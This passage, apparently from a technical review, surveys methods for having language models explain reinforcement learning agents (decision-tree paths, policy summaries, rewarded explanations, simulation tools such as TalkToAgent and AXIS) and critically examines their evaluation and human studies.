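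The path can distinguish between agents that make the same move. An engineer walking east might be a "rescue" agent, which clears rubble as soon as it finds any, or a "search" agent, which explores every room first. The tests on a rescue agent's path mostly check where the rubble is, while those on a search agent's path mostly check which rooms it has explored.

### What the hand-scored explanations got right

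An expert checked explanations that GPT-4 wrote in three conditions, with the prompt containing the tree path, a sample of the agent's states and actions, or no data on the agent's behaviour. GPT-4 then had to predict the agent's next action from its own explanation. Each score for the search and rescue agents is the share correct out of 20. The "fixed" agent follows a set route and ignores rubble and victims.

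| What GPT-4 had to identify | Tree path | State-action samples | No behaviour data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy of a search agent, ambiguous states | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy of a rescue agent, ambiguous states | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Strategy of the fixed agent | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Exact goal of a search agent, several steps away | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Exact goal of a search agent, one step away | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
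| Next action of a search agent, ambiguous states | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Next action of a rescue agent that has just reached a goal | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Next action of the fixed agent | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.35 |

In ambiguous states, the same move fits both strategies. Without the tree path, GPT-4 described the agent as rescuing, which was never right for a search agent. As with Frogger, the language model defaulted to what a sensible agent would do. The path was strong enough evidence to override that default.

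However, the path was much less informative about details. For distant goals, GPT-4 usually recognised that a search agent was exploring but named the right room in only a quarter of cases. When a rescue agent's current move completed its goal, prediction accuracy fell to 0.40, lower than with no behaviour data, because the path contains the rules for that move and almost nothing about the next one. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding the current observation to the prompt.

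A correct prediction doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. When given state-action samples, GPT-4 often predicted the fixed agent's next move because it noticed that the agent kept going north and south, but it never identified why the agent moved that way.

The agents in this test followed hand-written rules, so the researchers knew the true reason for each move. This makes the scoring unusually trustworthy, but hand-written rules are also easier to imitate. A rule such as "explore every room, then look for rubble" is already almost a decision tree, whereas a neural network may have no short equivalent.

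The language models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, all from 2023 or earlier, and the same hand scores appear in a paper from November 2023. In the first version of the work, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), the prompt could hold only five state-action examples. A current model can take in thousands of recorded steps and could probably recognise a search agent from them. The low scores for samples are therefore probably the most outdated part of the comparison. The 0.40 may be less outdated, because it results from information missing from the path.

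### Hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports hallucination rates of 0 to 15% for explanations based on the tree path, depending on the agent and the type of state, and 12 to 60% for explanations written without behaviour data. For the fixed agent, the rate was higher with state-action samples (57%) than with no data (30%). The paper reports that GPT-4 was more cautious when it had nothing to interpret.

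Explanations that rarely contain hallucinations can still be incomplete or wrong. When search agents had distant goals, only 15% of the path-based explanations contained a hallucination, but 75% failed to identify the goal. Hallucination rates also had no significant correlation with the accuracy of GPT-4's predictions. An invented detail about a distant room may not affect a prediction of the next move, and an explanation with no false statements may omit a fact needed to make that prediction.

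### When the tree and the agent disagree

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) measures how well a surrogate imitates a policy by the share of states in which both choose the same action:

F = (number of states where surrogate(s) = π(s)) / (total number of states)

If F is 0.95, the tree chooses a different action from the agent in one state out of 20. In those states, Zhang and colleagues' prompt would contain rules for one action and a request to explain another, and a fluent language model would probably find some way to connect them. Their procedure has no step for this case, but a program could easily compare the action at the end of the path with the agent's action and report that it has no reliable explanation if they differ.

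High agreement can also be uninformative. *ReShap*, a 2026 study of surrogates, had to leave out one type of surrogate for two Atari games because the recordings from one agent contained only one distinct action. A surrogate that always repeated that action would have an F of 1, but a path through it would contain no conditions to report.

A surrogate can perform well without acting like the original. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a decision tree replaced a neural network that controlled a system by applying forces to it. The tree succeeded in all 50 test episodes, but it rapidly switched the direction of the force where the network had applied smooth, damped forces. An explanation based on this tree would describe sudden thresholds that the network's behaviour doesn't show.

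Even if the tree chooses the right action, it may do so for different reasons than the agent. In an example from the first version of Zhang and colleagues' work, a user asks why the medic didn't consider the victim in room (2, 2). The language model answers that either the observation missed the victim or the medic left the victim out of its decision, which could be a flaw. The prompt encourages this answer by suggesting that information missing from the path may not matter to the agent.

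A third possibility is that the medic's policy did take the victim into account, but the tree predicted the medic's actions from other facts. A tree needs only enough tests to predict the action, so it can leave out a fact that the policy uses if another fact usually accompanies it. A developer could check by removing the victim from the simulation and seeing whether the medic moves differently.

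### Summaries of a whole policy

Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2025), in *From Actions to Words*, do without a surrogate. Their system, SySLLM, gives a language model a written record of many episodes and asks for a summary of how the agent behaves:

1. Run the agent for a number of episodes, 50 in the simpler environments.
2. Turn each observation and action into a caption with hand-written rules. An observation might become "The player is facing right. Inventory: 2 wood, 1 stone."
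3. Store the captions together with the rewards.
4. Put the record into a prompt with a description of the environment and instructions for interpreting the captions and writing the summary.
5. Generate ten summaries and choose one.

The program turns each of the ten summaries into an embedding, averages the embeddings, and picks the summary that is fifth closest to the average. The closest summaries tend to be general and the more distant ones more specific, so the fifth is a compromise. The program doesn't check the summaries against the record, so if all ten contain the same mistake, the chosen one will too.

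The system can describe habits that no explanation of a single decision would reveal. One agent had to look for a key and a door but could see only a 3 × 3 area. The system's summary described it as following the wall on its right and reacting only to nearby objects. The summary for an agent that acted at random described needless actions, such as repeatedly opening and closing doors.

To check SySLLM's summaries, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning wrote their own after watching about two minutes of video of each agent they evaluated. Recall was the share of the students' points that also appeared in SySLLM's summary, and precision was the share of SySLLM's points that the students accepted. Partial matches counted as half. Averaged over eight agents, recall was 0.840 and precision was 0.839. In a separate study with 200 participants, 75.5% preferred the text summary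 to a video summary.

These scores are good for a system with no special training, but they measure how well the explanations match the views of people who had seen a short video, not how well they match the policy. The experts gave the same label to a point about 70% of the time. For one agent, recall was 0.50 against one expert's summary and 0.92 against another's. All the experts rejected a claim that one agent "frequently checks for walls". A log of observations and actions cannot establish that claim, because looking at a wall isn't an action.

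Some claims in the summaries are easy to check. According to one summary, an agent finished in 15 to 25 steps with nearly maximal rewards. Over 500 test episodes, the agent took 20.25 steps on average, but its mean reward was 0.73 and it failed 7% of the time. A program could calculate such figures and put them in the prompt.

This would also help with what *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization* (2026) calls salience bias. In that work, a language model improves an agent's policy by reading records of the agent's attempts. When it saw the best, worst and median attempts, it focused too much on vivid failures. The researchers avoided this by showing it the median attempt together with statistics on all of them. A summary written for users could have the same bias and present a rare accident as typical behaviour.

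The opposite error is to miss rare behaviour, as can also happen with rollouts. For Crafter, a more complex game similar to Minecraft, the researchers recorded only five episodes per agent, so even behaviour that occurs in a fifth of episodes would be absent from the recordings about a third of the time.

Records that are too long for the prompt have to be summarised in several rounds. In the 2026 version of *From Actions to Words*, the program divides such a record into parts, summarises each part and then summarises the summaries. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this on a much larger scale to find out how agents change during training. Gemini 2.5 Flash shortens each recorded game from about 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) to 10,000, and another step combines the summaries from each batch of 36 games. Claude Opus 4.5 then reads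 50 batch summaries, which condense about 90 million tokens of play into 500,000. An error or omission at an early stage carries through to the end. The researchers treat the output as hypotheses, which is sensible for any summary produced this way.

### Rewarding explanations that reveal the action

*Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trains the language model to write better explanations instead of giving it more evidence. The model is given what happened before a decision but not the decision itself, so it cannot simply restate what the agent did. It is rewarded if a reader could work out the decision from its explanation.

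Asking people to judge every text would be expensive, so the researchers use three other language models as readers. These are unreliable judges, and a further network, called a flow model, tries to correct for their errors:

1. The explanation model writes a text about the situation.
2. Each reader model scores how well every possible action fits the text.
3. The flow model learns to turn random numbers into similar scores. It trains only on texts from which the readers picked the right action.
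4. For new texts, the flow model produces several sets of scores, and the average score for the agent's real action becomes the reward.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the explanation model to earn more reward.

In step 3, the flow model φ minimises the average of

‖(z₁ − z₀) − φ(t, zₜ)‖², where zₜ = t z₁ + (1 − t) z₀

Here z₀ is a set of random numbers, z₁ is a reader's scores, and t runs from 0 to 1. The network φ, which also receives the situation and the text, learns which way to move from any point on the straight line between z₀ and z₁. Each sentence also gets a reward equal to the change it makes to the score for the real action. If a sentence raises that score from 0.30 to 0.75, its reward is 0.45.

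Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the flow model's scores can be from real human judgments, and compare it with the limit for learning from the readers directly:

- With the flow model: ε + L √|A| · |σ − σᵣ|
- Without it: ε′ + √|A| · σᵣ

In these formulas, ε and ε′ are the errors in fitting the readers' scores, |A| is the number of possible actions, σᵣ is the size of the readers' random errors, and σ is the spread of the random numbers the flow model starts from. L is at least 1. If the fitting errors are equal, the flow model's limit can be lower only when σᵣ is more than half of σ. The researchers set σ to 1, so σᵣ would have to exceed 0.5, a very large error for scores between 0 and 1. The proof assumes random errors, so it doesn't cover a mistake that all three readers share.

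The experiments are better evidence for the method. In combat scenarios from StarCraft II, GPT-4o inferred the agent's action from 76.4% of the explanations, compared with 64.0% when the readers' scores served directly as rewards. The figure for OpenAI's o3-mini, with no extra training, was 45.5%. Masking any explicit mention of the action lowered the 76.4% only to 74.3%. People also inferred decisions from the explanations with 89.2% accuracy, but that test used mathematics questions rather than game-playing agents.

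A reader who infers the right action may still learn the wrong reason for it. Suppose an agent always attacks the nearest enemy, and in one battle the nearest enemy is also the weakest. The explanation "The enemy on the left is nearly dead, so finishing it off makes sense" would reveal the action and earn the full reward, even though the agent chose that enemy because it was nearest. The reasons in the initial training data don't come from the policy either. The researchers told another language model, o1-mini, which action the agent had taken and asked it to justify that action. This resembles the Frogger project, except that a language model supplies the reasons instead of human players.

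In roughly a quarter of the StarCraft cases, the text led GPT-4o to an action the agent hadn't taken. As with generated pictures, a program could run the same test before showing an explanation to a user.

### Rewarding explanations that name the real causes

More recent work uses different rewards, and the choice of reward determines what an explanation is good for. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a text according to the predicted probability that a person who reads it will make the correct decision. This reward could make an explanation very helpful, but it doesn't require the text to describe how any agent decided.

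*Self-CTRL* (2026) scores a language model's explanation of its own behaviour by how well an outside reader can use it to predict what the model will do with related inputs. This is a harder test than guessing one action, and the explanation about the nearly dead enemy would fail it once the weakest enemy was no longer the nearest. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) also has a second model predict outcomes by following the instructions in the explanations.

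*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the most direct reward for faithfulness. A program changes one factor in a question, then checks whether the model's answer changes and whether its explanation mentions the factor. The explanation earns a reward if both happen or neither does.

The researchers developed this test for language models that explain themselves, but it would also suit a reinforcement learning agent. A program could move the monster to the other end of the grid world and run the policy again. If the agent still goes up, an explanation that gives the monster as the reason would lose reward. The test has a weakness when the monster and the trap are each enough to keep the agent away. Removing only one would then change nothing, so an explanation would lose reward for mentioning either, although both matter. The program would also have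 to remove both together.

### Faithful enough to be useful

Zhang and colleagues accept that an explanation written after the fact may not represent the agent's actual decision process. They argue that it "only needs to be faithful enough to be *useful*", and that how faithful it must be depends on its purpose and audience. People use rough mental models to explain the behaviour of other people, pets and robots, and these models help people plan their own actions even when not fully accurate.

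This is a good argument for prediction, as it was for the intentions of the Overcooked agents. The method's accuracy of 0.90 for search agents suggests that a co-worker could use it to learn roughly what to expect. But its accuracy was only 0.40 for a rescue agent's next move after reaching a goal. An explanation can therefore be faithful enough to answer one question but not another, even though the text is equally fluent in both cases.

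The comparison with pets also leaves out how people correct their mental models. A dog's owner has watched it for years and notices when it behaves unexpectedly, but a new user of an agent may have little besides the explanation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, participants could not reliably tell which explanations contained hallucinations.

Other purposes need more than accurate predictions. Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues require explanations to represent both the agent's behaviour and the factors in its decisions. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which studies robots that write out their reasoning before they act, similarly distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. In the paper's account, researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from recorded reasoning and actions, but mechanistic faithfulness requires the reasoning to help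 cause the action, and verifying that usually takes controlled experiments.

Suppose a medic passes a victim, and the explanation is that the medic was exploring. That may be enough for a co-worker. An engineer who has to prevent it from happening again needs to know whether the policy gave the victim too little weight, which calls for a change to the rewards, or never detected the victim, which calls for a better sensor. If the explanation gives the wrong cause, the engineer could spend weeks on a change that doesn't fix the problem.

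## Language models that run simulations to answer questions

The language models in the previous section had to infer an agent's reasons from its past behavior. When several reasons fit that behavior, the models tend to choose the one a sensible agent would have had. A language model with a simulator can check whether a possible reason is right. To test whether one car changed lanes because of another, it can rerun the scene without the other car and see whether the first one still changes lanes.

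In these systems, the language model interprets the user's question and writes the answer, while the policy and the simulator supply the facts. Users can phrase questions however they like and propose any alternative that the language model can turn into instructions for the simulator. The language model can still request the wrong simulation or misdescribe the results.

### How TalkToAgent handles a question

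Kim and colleagues tested TalkToAgent on an agent that controls four connected water tanks. Two pumps feed the tanks, and the two upper tanks drain into the two lower ones. Every 20 seconds the agent sets each pump's voltage. It earns more reward the closer the lower tanks are to their target levels. Each pump affects both lower tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, plays five roles, each with its own instructions:

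- Coordinator: reads the question, picks a tool and fills in its settings, such as times and voltages. It returns an error if no tool fits.
- Coder: writes Python code for the tools that need it.
- Evaluator: checks whether the code does what the user asked for.
- Debugger: reads code that failed, together with the error message, and advises the coder.
- Explainer: turns the resulting charts into a short answer, using a description of the tanks.

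The coordinator has five tools. One estimates how much each variable, such as tank 2's distance from its target, contributed to an action. Another simulates what happens next and splits the expected reward by component and by time, which requires the coder to rewrite the reward function. A program could check the rewritten function exactly by adding up the components, but in the published procedure the evaluator, which is also a language model, checks it. The other three tools simulate a foil.

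For example, a user asks why the agent doesn't set pump 1 to 2.5 and pump 2 to 7.5 between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds:

1. The coordinator selects the tool for fixed actions and gives it the voltages and times.
2. The simulator runs the agent's own policy, then runs the same period with the two voltages held constant for ten steps. Afterwards the policy takes over again.
3. The program plots the water levels and rewards from both runs.
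4. The explainer answers that tank 1 would overshoot its target, tank 2 would fall short, and the reward would be much lower.

### Foils in free language and in code

A fixed action is the simplest of the three kinds of foil. TalkToAgent can hold it for as long as the user wants, whereas COViz forces only a single action.

The second kind is a manner of acting, such as "more conservative" or "bolder". The language model translates the description into a number, α, and a formula applies it to the agent's actions:

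new action now = previous new action + α × (original action now − previous new action)

With α = 1, the agent's actions are unchanged. If the agent raises a pump setting from 2 to 4 and leaves it there, α = 0.3 moves the altered setting to 2 + 0.3 × (4 − 2) = 2.6, then 2.6 + 0.3 × (4 − 2.6) = 3.02, and it reaches about 3.94 after ten steps. Values above 1 exaggerate each change. With α = 1.5, the setting jumps to 5, falls to 3.5 and rises again to 4.25.

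For a request for "opposite" control, TalkToAgent uses a different formula. It measures each original action from the starting value and reverses the difference, so a rise from 2 to 4 becomes a fall from 2 to 0. Setting α = −1 in the earlier formula would instead give 0, then −4, then −12.

These formulas define "conservative" as adjusting the pumps slowly, but an operator might mean keeping the tanks well away from overflowing. The formula also takes its original actions from the actual run. As written, it doesn't query the policy again at the water levels that the slower adjustments produce, so the altered run may look worse than one by a cautious controller that could still react to its mistakes.

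The third kind of foil is a whole new controller. In one question, the user proposes an on-off controller that runs pump 1 at 8 whenever the error of tank 1 is below zero and at 1 otherwise, with the same rule for pump 2 and tank 2. The coder writes this as a Python program, and the simulator runs it. If the program crashes, the debugger suggests a correction. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the resulting actions with the request and can reject them. It rejected one controller because pump 1 was not always at its maximum when tank 1 was below 0.2. The coder gets up to ten attempts.

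This is a much wider choice than van der Waa and colleagues' foil policy offers, and it doesn't need a bonus to make the agent leave its usual route. But it covers only simple rules, and Kim and colleagues instructed the coder to refuse requests for more advanced designs, including PID controllers, which are common in industry.

### What the tank tests measured

Kim and colleagues generated 90 questions, 20 for each tool except the one for new controllers, which had 10, and ran the set ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool for 97.5% of the questions with a few worked examples in its instructions, and for 96.6% without them. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model they tried, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most errors involved descriptions of how to act, such as "keep the same action", that another tool could also have handled. GPT-4.1 also filled in the settings correctly every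 time.

For new controllers, the researchers tried ten requests seven times each, with and without the debugger. The debugger reduced the average number of attempts and the number of requests that still failed after ten attempts. Without it, the coder often repeated the same kind of error, typically combining lists of numbers of different lengths.

The evaluator decided which controllers matched the request, so a wrong controller that it missed would have counted as a success. The researchers wrote the questions themselves, and real operators may ask vaguer ones. All the tests used the same tank system, and there was no user study. The 97.5% measures tool choice, which is necessary for a good answer, but not whether the answer was right.

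### How AXIS investigates a question

TalkToAgent normally runs one tool per question. AXIS, the system by Gyevnár and colleagues for explaining simulated cars, lets the language model carry out a series of experiments and choose each one in the light of the last. It has four queries:

| Query | What the simulator does |
|---|---|
| ADD(start, goal) | Adds a car with a given starting point and destination |
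| REMOVE(car) | Reruns the scene without a car |
| WHATIF(car, actions, time) | Makes a car take certain actions from a given time |
| WHAT(car, time) | Reports what a car was doing at a given time |

The process runs as follows:

1. The program turns the road layout and the recorded drive into text, with positions and speeds as lists of numbers and manoeuvres as named macro actions.
2. The language model receives this text and the user's question, and replies with one query.
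3. The simulator runs the query. Cars that the query doesn't control still follow their own policies, so they can react to the change.
4. The program turns the result into text, including the parts of the reward, such as time to the goal and sudden jolts.
5. The language model writes a provisional explanation.
6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat for up to ten rounds, or until the language model replies DONE.
7. The language model writes a final explanation from everything it has seen.

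In one scenario, car 0 is driving in the right-hand lane towards a junction. Car 1 cuts in from the left and brakes because it is about to turn right. Car 2 is waiting at the junction to let both of them pass. Car 0 moves to the left lane, and a user asks why.

DeepSeek-V3, one of the language models tested, based its answer on two experiments. In one, car 0 stayed in its lane and had to slow down significantly behind car 1, while in the other, car 1 didn't cut in and car 0 drove on smoothly without changing lanes. DeepSeek-R1's answer also included a run with car 1 removed, in which car 0 again had nothing to avoid.

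These experiments cover both readings of "why not". Forcing car 0 to stay in its lane shows what would have happened if it had stayed, and changing car 1's behaviour shows what would have made car 0 stay. The second experiment runs car 0's actual policy in a changed scene, so its result is evidence about how that policy responds to car 1.

### Results from ten driving scenarios

Gyevnár and colleagues tested five language models on 22 questions about ten scenarios, some of which included a driver behaving irrationally or a car hidden from view. In the baseline, each model explained the recorded drive without using the simulator.

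Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations. It gave each one a preference score from 1 to 5, which combined ratings for completeness, detail, satisfaction and trust. It also scored correctness from 1 to 5 by comparing the explanation with an expert's account. Finally, it used the explanation to pick the car's goal and next action from four options each. Each cell gives the baseline's result first and AXIS's second.

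| Model | Preference | Correctness | Goals right | Actions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.86 → 2.50 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.69 → 3.49 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.81 → 2.36 | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.19 → 3.15 | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.33 → 3.37 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

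Correctness rose for all five models and goal prediction rose for four, but preference and action prediction each dropped for three. There were only 22 questions, so a difference of 14 percentage points amounts to three questions.

With results pooled across the models, the judge identified 65% of goals with AXIS explanations, 52% with baseline explanations and 56% with no explanation. For next actions, it identified 57%, 53% and 53%, and all of the improvement came from Llama and GPT-4.1. Simulation therefore seems to help explain where a car is heading, but the evidence that it helps predict the next manoeuvre is much weaker.

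### How the scoring favours AXIS

AXIS produces an explanation in every round, while the baseline had only one answer. For each question, the researchers selected the AXIS round with the best combination of preference and correctness, instead of the final round, and reported those same two scores in the table.

This alone can produce an apparent improvement. Suppose a model's explanations are all equally good, but the judge's scores for them vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of five scores would then be about 0.6 points above a single score on average. AXIS ran for about five rounds on average, and its reported gains in correctness ranged from 0.23 to 0.64. The effect on correctness would be smaller than in this example, because preference also influenced the choice and successive explanations resemble each other.

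The paper's appendix gives average scores over all rounds for each scenario. Weighting the scenarios by their number of questions gives these gains in correctness over the baseline:

| Model | Best round | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +0.23 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.55 | +0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.45 | +0.03 |
| o4-mini | +0.64 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.27 | −0.07 |

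DeepSeek-V3's average can exceed its best-round figure because the appendix gives more weight to questions with more rounds. Llama's gain almost disappears. Llama usually continued for all ten rounds, which gave it the most chances to get a high score. The averages slightly understate AXIS's performance because they include early explanations written after a single simulation. Even so, only two of the five gains remain in full.

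A user could not get the best-round explanation in practice, because choosing it requires the expert's account of what happened. It would have been fairer to score the final explanation, or to let the baseline write five answers without a simulator and choose the best in the same way.

The preference scores fell for three models even with this advantage. Gyevnár and colleagues report that the judge often marked explanations down for leaving out raw data such as exact times and distances. They had instructed the models to omit this data, and they note that people may find it superfluous. They plan to compare the judge's scores with those of human participants.

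The expert accounts can also be wrong. In the first scenario, car 0 moves to the right-hand lane to prepare for a right turn, but the account in the appendix describes a move to the left. A judge that followed this account closely would have penalised a correct explanation.

### Can a language model judge explanations?

Using language models to judge explanations is spreading because they are much cheaper than human participants. *ORCAID* (2026), which builds surrogates for reinforcement learning policies, had six language models score the surrogates and pick a winner. The evidence on whether such judges are reliable is mixed, and most of it comes from explanations of other kinds of software.

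In *XAI-Arena*, Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 rate explanations of predictions on eight qualities and compared some of its ratings with those of 48 people. The overall correlation was 0.69, but it covers only four explanations, each rated on all eight qualities. Part of it may arise simply because people and the model both scored clarity higher than usefulness in decisions. For usefulness in decisions alone, the correlation was −0.89, though four explanations are too few to establish much.

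The judge's faithfulness ratings are more worrying. They had almost no correlation (−0.13) with the results of an objective test that removes the features an explanation lists as most important and measures how much the prediction changes. They correlated strongly with how stable an explanation was under small changes to the input, but a stable explanation can be consistently wrong.

Judges can also disagree with each other. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), two language models gave similar ratings for trustworthiness (correlation 0.86), but a third model's ratings had essentially no correlation with either. None of the three models' ratings correlated significantly with the results of a user study. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) found that both language models (0.51) and people (0.46) scored longer explanations higher,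 so using human ratings doesn't remove the bias toward length.

Language models are better at judging explanations when they are asked specific questions. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared language models' judgments of explanations of software failures with those of 12 people. The models and people agreed well on whether an explanation gave the cause and a useful action, but less well on whether it was brief enough.

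*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) reports the most encouraging results. It tested how well language models judge explanations of why a system had denied a request. The researchers could establish whether following an explanation would get the request approved. When asked whether it would, GPT-6 Luna rated a working explanation above a non-working one 97% of the time, counting ties as half, where guessing would give 50%. A smaller model, Gemma-4-31B, reached 92%, but Qwen3.8-27B reached only 67%. When asked only about overall quality, in a separate prompt, Luna scored 89%.

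By this standard, AXIS's correctness score is more trustworthy than its preference score, because the correctness score is based on a comparison with a written account. A current model would probably also be a better judge than Claude 3.5, but even an accurate judge would not correct for choosing the best round.

Explanation methods can also be evaluated without ratings. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a language model a deliberately broken agent and an explanation method, and asking it to repair the agent. In one planned test, the fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99, which makes the agent settle for small treasures nearby. The explanation method's score is how well the repaired agent performs. A control condition with no explanation method would show whether the explanations helped,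 since a good programmer might find the fault by reading the code. Rachum and colleagues have published only the design so far.

### Wrong simulators, poor queries and overconfident answers

A simulation can give a wrong answer if the simulator is wrong. AXIS was tested under nearly ideal conditions, because the simulator that answered the queries was also the world the cars drove in, and the program had every driver's policy. On a real road, it would not have the other drivers' policies. If a simulated driver always yields and the real one wouldn't, a correctly run simulation can still produce the false statement "staying in my lane would have been safe".

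The language model may not detect errors in the facts it is given. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) attached language models to an agent that tracks electricity demand in Germany and adjusts generation. They added 600 megawatts to the demand readings for ten time steps, which shifted the agent's estimate by up to 490 megawatts. The language models wrote 30 explanations during this period and did not flag a problem in any of them. GPT-4o described one of the agent's reactions as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

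The error was under 1% of the grid's capacity, and the researchers did not test whether a simple statistical alarm would have caught it. They also used older models and asked them for a single sentence about practical implications. Still, nothing in TalkToAgent or AXIS would make a language model more likely to detect a faulty simulator than these models were to detect faulty readings. A better safeguard would be to compare earlier forecasts with what later happened, which a program could do without a language model.

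A poor choice of query is a separate problem. Removing car 1 from the lane-change scene shows that car 1 mattered, but not whether car 0 was reacting to car 1 cutting in or to its braking. That would take a WHATIF query in which car 1 cuts in and then keeps its speed. A single REMOVE query can also miss a cause if another cause is enough to produce the outcome on its own, as with the monster and the trap.

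The models in AXIS's tests made such errors. Around the seventh round, Llama tended to turn to an unrelated question, usually by removing a car it had not tested before, and then base its explanation only on that result. Scores dropped, then mostly recovered in the next round. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-V3's low correctness to using REMOVE and WHATIF too little. That may be right, but its score of 3.18 was barely below GPT-4.1's 3.23, and it improved more over its own baseline than GPT-4.1 did.

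Even after a good experiment, a language model's answer can include claims that the results don't support. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that car 0 changed lanes "exclusively" to avoid car 1. The experiments it cited show that car 0 would not have changed lanes without car 1's manoeuvre, but they don't rule out other necessary conditions, such as a free lane on the left or a route that continued straight on.

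TalkToAgent's answer about the on-off controller has a similar flaw. The controller did worse than the agent in simulation, and the answer attributes this to the controller's abrupt switching. But according to another of TalkToAgent's answers, the agent mainly uses pump 1 to correct tank 2 and pump 2 to correct tank 1. The user's controller instead paired pump 1 with tank 1 and pump 2 with tank 2. This pairing could partly or fully explain the poor result, and a second simulation with the pumps swapped would have tested this.

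In another case, the level of tank 1 briefly moved the wrong way after a change of target, and the user asked whether opposite control would prevent this. Kim and colleagues report in the main text that it immediately reduced the effect in tank 1 but worsened it in tank 2. According to the answer printed in the supplement, however, opposite control amplifies the effect and destabilises both tanks. Both versions advise against opposite control, but only one answers the user's question correctly.

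The wording of the request can encourage such answers. Raval and colleagues selected moments when their agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction, although its own planner rated the opposite direction as better. They asked the language models why the agent chose the action, and gave them context that implied it was right. The models justified the action in 80% to 95% of cases. A neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the situation, might have produced fewer justifications, but the researchers did not try one. A system that runs simulations could at least compare the agent's action with the alternatives before asking for an explanation.

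### Other systems from 2026

Some newer systems give the language model less freedom. In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use one only to turn the user's question into a database query. The query retrieves matching states and actions from the agent's records, and a clustering algorithm groups them. The program then keeps the conditions that are constant across the common cases in each group and fills in a template to produce the answer. The researchers tried using three language models to write the answer instead, but these left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

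Their program can then turn the explanations back into rules and let the rules control the environment in place of the agent. If the rules perform badly, the explanations have left out something important. As with any surrogate, though, good performance doesn't prove that the agent follows the same rules. The system works from records alone, so it can answer "When do you do X?" but not "What would happen if you did Y?"

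*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) applies the same division of labour to planning. Language models translate the user's questions and goals into formal logic, a separate program computes the explanation, and another language model words it to suit the user. The system also shows up to three suggested questions as buttons. These could help with poor queries, because a user who doubts an answer may not know what to ask next.

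*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) considers a language model that controls a system by turning a user's written request into actions. Its method estimates the report the user would have received if they had made a different request under the same conditions. Asking about a different request may be more practical for people who direct agents in words, since the request is the part they can change.

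## What people learn from the explanations

Researchers test explanations on people in four main ways. They ask participants which explanation they prefer, or how satisfied they are and how much they trust the agent. They also test whether participants can correctly predict what the agent will do, or complete a task such as finding out why the agent failed. Several studies measured both opinions and performance, and the explanation that people liked was often not the one that helped them most.

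### What people prefer

The survey that van der Waa and colleagues published with their method measured only preference. They showed 82 people pairs of explanations for the grid world with the monster and asked which one helped them more to understand the agent. They then asked which properties had guided these choices. Participants tended to favour explanations of a whole policy over those of a single action, and explanations with ample information over those with little.

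The researchers had prepared the examples, so the survey did not test the output of a working system. They also point out that the best next move in such a simple grid was usually obvious, which may have made explanations of a single action seem trivial. Some examples were contrastive and others listed every consequence, but contrast was not among the properties participants could choose from, so the survey doesn't show whether people like contrastive explanations, the main subject of the paper. A participant who misunderstood an explanation could still have sincerely reported that it helped.

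### Questions about teams of robots

Boggess and colleagues tested their 2022 method, which filters irrelevant conditions out of its answers, on 116 people from university mailing lists. Participants read explanations of a search-and-rescue team and answered questions such as whether a robot would rescue the victim on a particular map. They got an average of 5.2 out of 6 questions right with filtered explanations and 2.3 with unfiltered ones. They also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven scales, including satisfaction and trust.

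The gap is large, but the unfiltered explanations were a weak baseline. In the published examples, "when" and "why not" questions have yes-or-no answers, and a "what" question has six options. If the other questions had the same form, people with unfiltered explanations did no better than guessing, which would score about 2.3 out of 6. This is probably because those explanations left out which robots have to cooperate, a rule that the filters supply. The questions also began with "Based on the explanation", so the study mostly shows that people can apply a rule once they have read it.

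The same participants compared charts showing the order of tasks with animations. On average, they answered 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the charts and 0.9 with the animations, yet they rated the charts significantly higher only for completeness. Boggess and colleagues suspect that people liked the animations.

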